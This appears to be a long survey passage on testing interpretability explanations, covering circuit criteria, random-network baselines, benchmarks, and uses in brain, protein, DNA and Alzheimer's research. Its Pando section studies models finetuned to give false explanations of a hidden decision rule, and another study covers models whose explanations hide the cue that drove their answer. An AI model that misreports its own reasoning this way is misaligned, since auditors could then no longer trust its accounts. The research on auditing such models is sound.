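Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In one example, Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It reported none in the control trial.

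The 20% is low, but neither objection to verbalisers explains it. The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so recovering the prompt's text would not reveal the concept, and general knowledge would not reveal which concept Lindsey had chosen. The model also reported the injection before it had written anything that might have given the concept away. The report must therefore have depended on the activations.

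In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations before the word, the model answered that the word was intended. Its answers seem to have depended on its earlier activations, and not only on the text.

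Researchers can check only whether the model detects the injected concept and names it correctly. Opus 4.1 also described the injected thought as too intense and unnatural, which may be embellishment suggested by the prompt. Lindsey did not establish what mechanism produces the reports. It is also unclear how the results carry over to states that arise in normal use, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

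## Criteria for accepting an explanation

Researchers rarely know the right explanation of a model's behaviour in advance, so they judge proposed explanations by indirect tests. Barez and colleagues collect the main tests in one framework and suggest formulas for them. Suppose a team claims that a circuit, a small set of components and the connections between them, makes a model choose correctly between "is" and "are". The model's performance, M, is its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The circuit's effect, s, is how much M falls when the team ablates the circuit.

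| Criterion | Measure | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with interventions | Correlation across prompts between s and the importance a method gives the circuit | In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, features that a truth probe weighted heavily often had little effect on the answer |
| Completeness | Share of prompts on which s reaches a chosen minimum | Shilov and colleagues' neuron groups accounted for a layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts |
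| Stability across seeds | Average similarity of the results from different random starting points | Many transcoder features change when researchers train the transcoder again |
| Stability across paraphrases | 1 − (variance of s) / (average of s²), over rewordings of a prompt | s is 4 for one wording and −4 for another, which gives 0 |
| Necessity | Share of M that the model loses without the circuit | A backup circuit takes over, so M hardly falls |
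| Sufficiency | Share of M that remains with only the circuit intact | The head that continues a repeated pattern cannot do so without an earlier head |
| Specificity | Size of s for this behaviour, divided by the total over this and other behaviours | Ablating the circuit harms arithmetic as much as verbs |
| Usefulness to people | Accuracy at predicting the model's answers with the explanation, minus accuracy without it | Readers find the explanation clear but predict no better |

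An explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on another. If a method rates a circuit's importance at 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts where the circuit's measured effect is 10, 20 and 30, the ratings correlate perfectly with the effects but are off by 18 on average. Similarly, a circuit with an effect of 40 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others has the same average effect as a circuit with an effect of 4 on every prompt. If a prompt counts as covered when the effect is at least 1, the first circuit covers 10% of prompts and the second covers all of them.

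### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues define the two scores as follows:

necessity = 1 − (average M with the circuit ablated) / (average M of the intact model)

sufficiency = (average M with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (average M of the intact model)

Suppose M averages 5 in the intact model, 1 with the circuit ablated, and 3.5 with only the circuit intact. Necessity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and sufficiency is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The team should also run both tests on random sets of components of the same size. If M is 4.9 with a random set ablated and 0.5 with only that set intact, the set's necessity is 0.02 and its sufficiency is 0.1, so the circuit's scores are not due to its size alone.

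Suppose that ablating the circuit lowers performance by 4 on verbs, 0.5 on pronouns and 0.5 on arithmetic. The specificity score is the drop on verbs divided by the total drop, which is 4/5, or 0.8. If the team adds ten more behaviours, each with a drop of 0.5, the score falls to 4/10, or 0.4, although the circuit is the same. Specificity scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same control behaviours.

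The necessity and sufficiency formulas also assume that an M of zero means the model has no ability left. If M were the percentage of correct choices between two verbs, guessing would give 50%. A circuit whose removal reduced accuracy from 90% to 50% would have a necessity of only 0.44, even though the model could do no better than guess without it. A circuit that did no better than guessing on its own would have a sufficiency of 0.56. The faithfulness formula that Arora and colleagues used for neurons avoids this problem by subtracting the performance of a model with everything ablated.

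Circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

### Results from networks that have learned nothing

One null baseline is a random set of components. A more demanding one applies the whole method to a network with random weights, much as control tasks train a probe to predict random labels.

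In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and then to judge whether marked tokens fitted the descriptions. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a further control that replaced a token's embedding with new random numbers each time the token appeared.

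This control suggests that random networks score so well because they still process a repeated word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "Monday", and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they responded to only one or a few, a difference the score did not reflect.

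Random versions of the smallest models did score noticeably lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer models had also found a clear gap. Heap and colleagues accept that some SAE features reflect what a model has learned, but their result means that a high average score is not evidence of this, because a network that has learned nothing can also get one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should turn such comparisons into statistical tests. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests produce about 500 false positives.

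Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake by testing every layer and direction for a property. A correction for the number of tests fixes that, but it does not help when a random network really does carry information about the property. For this case, the paper proposes to run the method on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

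If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained model, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

When the paper applied this test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers, and the test measures what training added to it. Failing the test doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment or that its other layers lack grammar.

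The choice of null model therefore determines what a comparison tests. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The null models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Comparing the trained model with a fully random network would have made it look as if the layers had added information that was already in the embeddings. Other nulls include shuffled labels, random rotations of the activations and partly trained versions of the model. Several take no more compute than running the model once.

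### When several explanations fit equally well

A result can beat every null baseline and still fit explanations that contradict one another. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces the network's output perfectly. When X is 1, each unit alone has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't determine which explanation to accept, because A alone and B alone are the same size.

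More interventions help here. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation "only B matters" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, which leaves the explanation that both matter.

More than one explanation may fit a real network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations such as "and" and "or".

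One way to test an explanation is to start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for parts that behave like the algorithm's variables under activation patching. In one study, two candidate algorithms both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, so even a perfect score on interventions did not identify the algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. This number fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but nobody has shown that it does, and exhaustive counts are impossible at that scale.

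Researchers disagree about how much it matters that more than one explanation can fit the evidence. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. A claim to have found *the* algorithm, however, does require uniqueness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who cannot rule out the alternatives report every explanation that fits.

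### Benchmarks for circuits and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks. It uses four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks use sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version that provides the activations for patching. Part of the test data is private.

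In the first of the benchmark's two tracks, a method ranks the model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on, and measures faithfulness at each size. It summarises the resulting curve in two ways, because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One summary is the area under the curve, which is higher when the circuits do the task well. The other is the distance between the curve and 1, which is zero when the circuits behave exactly like the full model. Circuits can score well on the first and poorly on the second if they leave out components that work against the right answer, because they can then do the task better than the model. On the Mary and John task in Gemma 2 2B, one method's circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model did, averaged over circuit sizes, which makes them poor descriptions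 of the model even though they do the task well.

None of the four models has a known correct circuit, so Mueller and colleagues added a fifth, which they trained to perform the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified. The figures below come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB. Attribution patching uses slopes to estimate the effect of patching each connection, without running every patch.

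| Method | Distance from GPT-2 on the Mary and John task (0 is best) | Distance from Llama 3.1 on hard science questions (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (AUROC, 1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching towards average activations | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with slopes averaged over several inputs | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
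| Attribution patching with slopes averaged over several activations | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

All three methods clearly beat a random ranking. The method in the second row was better than the one in the third row at recovering the known circuit, even though it imitated GPT-2 much less well. The known circuit comes from only one specially trained model, so this result can't establish that the two scores generally disagree. It is still a reason not to assume that a circuit that imitates the model well is the one the model uses, as we would expect from the results on identifiability.

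The second track tests whether methods can find a variable, such as the position of the repeated name, in the activations. Directions trained with DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than the raw activation values. In the later competition, one team achieved large gains with nonlinear mappings. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted mappings can fit any algorithm to any network, so those gains should be compared with results from a random model before they count as progress.

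In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) consider such benchmarks too controlled to reveal much about frontier models. In their competition, entrants are given an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict from the model's internals whether it would still solve altered versions. The organisers check the predictions by running the model on those versions. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe may have done little better than chance.

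### Do internal methods help when a model won't explain itself?

An auditor can sometimes learn how a model makes decisions just by asking it. In those cases, a tool that reads activations may seem to work even if it adds no information. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates information in the model's answers from information in its activations.

One study finetuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields, such as colour and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree that depends on one to four of these fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their answers truthfully. Another third learned to give false explanations that cited only irrelevant fields, and the rest received no training in explanation.

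For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers and tried to infer the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The baseline used only the ten examples, while each of the other conditions added either the model's own explanation or the output of one internal method. The table gives the percentage of new answers predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

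| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
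| None, but a program that assumes a decision tree replaces GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the models worked at least as well as any internal method when their answers were truthful. When the answers were untruthful, only gradients and relevance patching helped. Gradients measure how strongly the yes-or-no decision responds to a small change in each field, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The lens, the SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

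The last row of the table weakens even the positive result. A program that took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples, without using the model's internals, predicted almost as well as relevance patching, although the program had the advantage of knowing what form the rule took. Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying which fields the rule used. On a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly named fields, it reached 78.4% for models without explanation training, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with only the examples.

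Zhong and colleagues also examined what the methods measured. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in its relevance patching score, but about 2% of the variation in its logit lens score. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens score depended on which field it was. The lens was detecting the subject of the prompt, much as a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

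The test covers one small model, simple rules and randomly chosen examples. The SAEs came from an existing collection for Gemma 2, so they may have missed what finetuning added. Pando also uses language models as readers, so it does not measure whether an explanation would help a person. Zhong and colleagues still find the failures worrying, because a real audit would be harder.

### Saying in advance what would refute a claim

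Leavitt and Morcos were already calling for stricter tests in 2020. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, citing work on single neurons as one of two main examples, and urged researchers to state hypotheses that could turn out to be false.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a more specific criterion in *What Would Falsify It?*. Researchers should test each claim that a model uses a variable against a control that removes the variable's identity but matches, as closely as possible, anything else that could produce the effect. They should also check and report what they could not match, such as the size of the edits. The claim fails if the control produces much the same effect. Researchers should set the control and the threshold before seeing the test data, and analyse those data only once.

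Eftekharizadeh tested whether an expert's opinion affected the computation behind a model's explanation even when the explanation didn't mention the expert. Three models answered multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. The sentence made them choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Two of the models mentioned the expert in under 2% of their explanations, and the third did so in 6.4%.

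Two of the controls show what ordinary tests can miss:

- Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changed a measure of the coming explanation by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from patching in anything at all.
- In one model, a linear direction recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly, and editing along it had more effect than editing along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect.

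A control using the usual random direction would not have ruled out the second claim. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, the scrambled control must account for less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its margin of error. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits along the real and scrambled directions differed in size, which could explain the result. Even a clean pass is necessary but not sufficient for accepting an explanation. A failure leaves the explanation unestablished rather than disproved, since the model might use the variable through a route that the experiment did not test.

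### Where the criteria conflict

A correct explanation can fail a test of necessity, stability or specificity. If a model has two circuits that can each do a task, neither is necessary, so a correct explanation that identifies only one of them fails the necessity test. If several explanations fit equally well, a method that returns a different one for each random seed may be correct every time and still score badly on stability. Specificity tests penalise components that the model uses for several tasks, such as the representation of France that Claude seems to use for questions about the country's capital, language and continent.

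Completeness also conflicts with usefulness to people. Adding components to a circuit usually brings it closer to the full model, but people can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once. Even false explanations can be useful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of meaningless highlights from which users can learn when to distrust a model.

Barez and colleagues concede that running all their tests could take too many resources for large studies, that their thresholds have little theoretical basis, and that other formulas may suit some cases better. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended DAS partly by arguing that an explanation is adequate if it predicts and controls behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to such pragmatic views that tests of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if they lack a null baseline. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is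 to find hypotheses, but asks for the full set of checks once researchers present a hypothesis as a finding.

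## Use in science and medicine, where a wrong explanation is costly

Researchers who interpret a model often want to learn about something outside it, such as a brain, a protein or a disease. An explanation of the model supports a conclusion about that subject only if it describes the model correctly and the model represents the subject accurately.

Suppose a model predicts from a blood sample whether someone has a disease. A researcher reports that the model relies on the level of some protein, and concludes that the protein plays a part in the disease. The report is wrong if the protein level can be decoded from the model's activations but doesn't affect its prediction. Even if the model does use the protein level, the conclusion about the disease could be wrong, for example if the protein builds up in storage and the hospital stored patients' samples longer than healthy people's. If each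 inference has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 49%.

Most tests of explanations check only whether they correctly describe what the model learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) discusses an earlier system that learned rules from pneumonia patients' records, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule was readable, so there was no doubt about what the system had learned. The pattern in the records was also real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

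Researchers can avoid depending on either inference by turning the explanation into a prediction about the world and testing it. A correct prediction counts as evidence even if the explanation was wrong about the model. If the prediction fails, researchers still have to find out which inference was wrong.

### Explaining a model that predicts brain activity

Neuroscientists use language models to predict how the brain responds to language. In one widely used dataset, three volunteers listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers run the same stories through a language model and fit an encoding model for each voxel:

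predicted response = w · h

An encoding model is a linear probe whose label is a brain measurement, such as the activity in one voxel. Its input h is the language model's activations for the words of the previous few seconds. A person can't tell from the probe's thousands of weights what the voxel responds to.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, translated encoding models into short phrases. Their method works on any function f that turns a text into a number:

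1. They run f on the three-word phrases in a corpus and draw 30 at random from the 50 with the highest values.
2. GPT-3 names a theme that these phrases have in common. It produces five candidate explanations.
3. For each candidate, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't.
4. They score each candidate and keep the best one.

score = (average f on the fitting sentences − average f on the others) / standard deviation of f

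The second step can produce a made-up explanation, because a language model asked for a common theme will name one whether or not it exists. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations in ordinary language can convey more complex patterns to people than earlier formats could, but warns that language models may make up these explanations.

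The last two steps guard against this. On 54 artificial functions with a known theme, the full method found the right theme 88% of the time, compared with 75% when GPT-3 named themes without scoring. With heavy noise added to the values used to pick the phrases, the full method fell to 68% and the version without scoring to 46%.

Singh and colleagues explained 1,500 voxels from the three volunteers. One voxel's top phrases included "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples", and the resulting explanation was "food preparation". The average score was 1.27 standard deviations. But the score measures how the encoding model responds to the new sentences, and no one had measured a brain's response to them. The score therefore supports only the first inference, and the paper presents its explanations as hypotheses to test in later scans.

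### Stories written to test the explanations

*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the later scans, which used the same three people. For each person, the researchers started with 500 explained voxels and kept the 40 with the most stable encoding models, meaning that versions built on two language models, LLaMA and OPT, ranked phrases similarly. They then picked 17 of these by hand, choosing voxels with varied explanations.

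GPT-4 then wrote 17-paragraph stories, with each paragraph based on one voxel's explanation. The volunteers read these new stories on a screen at roughly the pace of speech, although the encoding models were built using stories they had heard. For each voxel, the researchers compared its average response during its own paragraph with its average during all the others.

The response rose in 41 of the 51 voxels, by an average of 0.198 standard deviations, and the effect was statistically significant in each person. This tests the second inference because the researchers measured the brain itself, so an explanation that fitted the encoding model perfectly would still have failed if the model was wrong about the voxel.

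The gap between the encoding model and the brain is clearest in the volunteer who read six stories (the others read two each). The figures are in standard deviations.

| Explanation of the voxel | Rise predicted by the encoding model | Rise measured in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| Time | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
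| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| Average of all 17 voxels | 1.49 | 0.26 |

The encoding models predicted a rise for all 17 voxels, and 14 showed one. The difference in size between the predicted and measured rises is less serious than it looks, because scans are noisy and the encoding models make extreme predictions for text that dwells on a single theme. Antonello and colleagues estimate that the best attainable average for this person was between 0.53 and 0.83, so the stories' average was about a third to a half of the best attainable. This estimate is rough because it comes from the encoding models' predictions.

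To find out why some voxels failed, the researchers checked the earlier steps. GPT-4's paragraphs matched their explanations, and the match was no better for voxels that responded than for those that didn't. The paragraphs also raised most encoding models' predictions. By elimination, the researchers attribute the failures to the encoding models, and so to the second inference. Voxels with more stable encoding models responded more strongly, which fits this diagnosis. Noise may also explain some failures, as one volunteer moved more than twice as much as the others.

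A successful test supports the claim that text about food preparation raises a voxel's activity compared with the rest of the story, but doesn't show that the voxel is specialised for food preparation. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", for example, but the researchers think it more likely that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. GPT-4's instructions also included some of the highest-scoring phrases, so to a small extent the stories tested those phrases as well as the explanation. In other voxels with the same explanations but different top phrases, the average rise was 0.14 instead of 0.19.

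A short phrase also leaves out much of what a voxel does. Encoding models that used one yes-or-no question about the text predicted responses about half as well as full encoding models. When the researchers tried to drive one voxel with two different explanations, usually only one worked. Voxels, like neurons, seem to respond to several things.

A test on whole brain regions gave an odder result. Neuroscientists have long known that the parahippocampal place area responds to places, and the method's first explanation for it, "scenes and settings", matched this. But text about places also activated two neighbouring place areas, so the researchers searched for an explanation whose text would activate only this one, and got "unappetizing foods". A scan confirmed the prediction in the one volunteer tested, but "unappetizing foods" would be a strange account of what the region does.

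These tests used the most promising voxels. A broader search divided the prefrontal cortex of two volunteers into small candidate regions and kept those with stable explanations. In one person, 47 of 73 regions responded significantly to stories about their explanations, and in the other, 21 of 128 did. These two rates differ widely and the results come from only three people, so it is still very uncertain how often an explanation of an encoding model is also true of a brain.

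### Features in a protein model

Protein language models treat each amino acid in a protein's chain as a token. One such model, ESM-2, learned to fill in missing amino acids, much as BERT fills in missing words. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on the six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, with 10,240 features per layer. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have labelled parts of proteins, such as binding sites.

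Up to 2,548 SAE features per layer matched a label, compared with at most 46 "neurons". These "neurons" were the 320 dimensions of the model's residual stream, not MLP neurons, so the SAE had 32 times as many chances to match. At best, about 25% of the features and 14% of the dimensions matched. The range of biological concepts matched is a fairer comparison, and the SAEs still did much better, with 143 concepts against 15.

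Simon and Zou sensibly counted a labelled region as found if a feature fired anywhere in it, since scoring each amino acid separately can give a very low score to a feature that is always correct. One feature fired on just two amino acids in each of 45 proteins of a certain family, while the label covered hundreds of amino acids per protein. Every firing was correct, but the feature found only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, for an F1 score of about 0.02. The more lenient rule raised its recall to 100%, so a matched feature may recognise only a small part of what its label describes.

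Each match between a feature and a biological concept had to hold in a second set of 25,000 proteins. These proteins had not been used to find the matches, but ESM-2 may have been trained on them. SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights had no features that matched the biological concepts, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid. This result is more encouraging than that of a similar control on text by Heap and colleagues, in which descriptions of a random network's features scored about as well as descriptions of a trained network's features.

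An intervention supports the first inference for a few features. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features fired on this pattern. When the researchers strengthened them at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. Features that fired on any glycine affected only the position where the researchers changed them. For most other matches, the evidence is a correlation. In earlier work, up to 63% of a protein model's strongest attention weights linked amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, against 1.3% by chance. *From conservation scores to language models* points out that this match is also a correlation and does not prove that the model relies on the structure.

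The claims about biology came from cases where a feature seemed to fire by mistake. One feature fired on a known motif, the Nudix box, and also on a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labelled with it. Another database, InterPro, listed the motif for that protein, so Swiss-Prot was probably missing a label. The features also suggested new binding sites in some bacterial enzymes, but nobody had confirmed these sites, and Simon and Zou did no laboratory tests.

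Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, praised the comparison with the shuffled model but asked whether an SAE was needed to find the missing labels. BLAST, a standard tool that searches for similar sequences, could probably have supplied them. The match in InterPro shows that the label suggested by the feature was correct, but also that biologists already had the information.

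Other teams have since reported features in protein models. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, present these features as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms. A study of small antibodies, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, found amino acids that may make the molecules more stable in heat, but notes that interpreting a feature still depends heavily on experts.

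### Features in a DNA model

Evo 2 is a language model of DNA with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on genomes from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes training SAEs on layer 26. One feature fired on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

Another team, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), tested that feature in *LAMBDA* on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it fired throughout the genome or in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best existing tool, Genomad, scored about 0.79. The feature does detect prophages, and it is impressive that Evo 2 developed it without labeled data. But its interpretation as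 a prophage feature is less reliable than a few good examples would suggest.

LAMBDA also gives an idea of how often an apparent mistake is a discovery. At least two of the DNA models flagged 305 regions that the reference data did not list as prophages. The team reviewed each region by hand and judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 possible ones. Most of the others showed only weak signs of a virus or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. These flags came from classifiers rather than from the SAE feature, but they suggest that not every unexplained firing is a missing label.

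According to Arc Institute's progress report *Evo 2*, 16 of 285 viruses designed with the model could reproduce in bacteria. The team also designed DNA whose accessibility inside a cell should follow a set pattern, and measurements in mouse stem cells agreed closely with the predictions (AUROC 0.92 to 0.95). These experiments show that the model's designs can work, but they don't test whether anyone has explained its features correctly, because a model can design a working virus even if none of its features is labeled correctly.

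The preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, states that the model "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". The 2026 *Nature* version more carefully states that it learns "representations associated with biological features", which fits the evidence better. A broader comparison, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, found SAE features easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activations on 42 of 55 tests using human genome annotations.

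### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA. The model processes the short fragments of DNA that circulate in blood, along with methylation, a chemical mark that affects which genes are active. Prima Mente used the model's activations to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

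Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies investigated what the classifier relies on. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the last layer. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the diagnosis. About nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all of them correlated strongly with fragment length. Researchers had linked Alzheimer's to methylation before, but not to fragment length.

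Slopes are better evidence than probes that a model uses a feature, though the team did not report ablating the nine features or comparing them with an SAE from a random model. Its test of fragment length without Pleiades was more useful for assessing the claim about the disease. The researchers computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data and fitted a simple logistic regression, which they tested on 25 people from a separate study.

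| Information used by the simple classifier | AUROC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result for fragment length is better than chance, but the intervals are so wide that its advantage over methylation is uncertain. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, the AUROC would be based on 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would then change 13 pairs and lower the AUROC by 0.08.

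The second inference is even weaker, because fragment length might differ due to the disease or due to how the samples were collected and processed. A test on people with Parkinson's disease gave an AUROC of 0.51, which the team takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. An artefact in the Alzheimer's samples could produce the same result, although it would have to occur in both studies. Goodfire acknowledges these limits, calls the work an early proof of concept, and reports that validation in larger groups is under way. No laboratory experiment has tested a mechanism.

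Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page is less cautious, calling the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model. The published evidence comes from Goodfire and Prima Mente, and it would take a larger study by an outside group to justify that description. It is already reasonable to claim that interpretation can help researchers choose what to test first. According to a Goodfire customer story, Prima Mente had too many possible signals to validate them all by experiment. Interpretation gave it a reason to start with fragment length, which can save work even if the idea turns out to be wrong.

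### Should medicine use only models that people can read?

A scientist can drop a hypothesis that fails, but a doctor may have to act on an explanation before anyone has tested it on the patient. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that explanations added afterwards are not good enough for such decisions. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace it. If an explanation agrees in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

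Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. In one of Rudin's examples, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. Such a model makes the first inference unnecessary, because the rules are the model. It also helps with the second, since a doctor who reads a rule implying that asthma protects against pneumonia can object before anyone uses it.

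London (2019) argues the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should ask for proof that a model is accurate and helps patients, whether or not anyone can explain it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards but recommend thorough validation instead.

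Validation has the strong advantage of testing the second inference directly, but it covers only the kinds of patient in the study. The asthma rule would have passed a test on records from the same hospitals. Rudin's argument is strongest where a short list of rules can perform the task. No known short list of rules can answer questions about a patient's notes, so the choice Rudin describes has hardly existed for language models.

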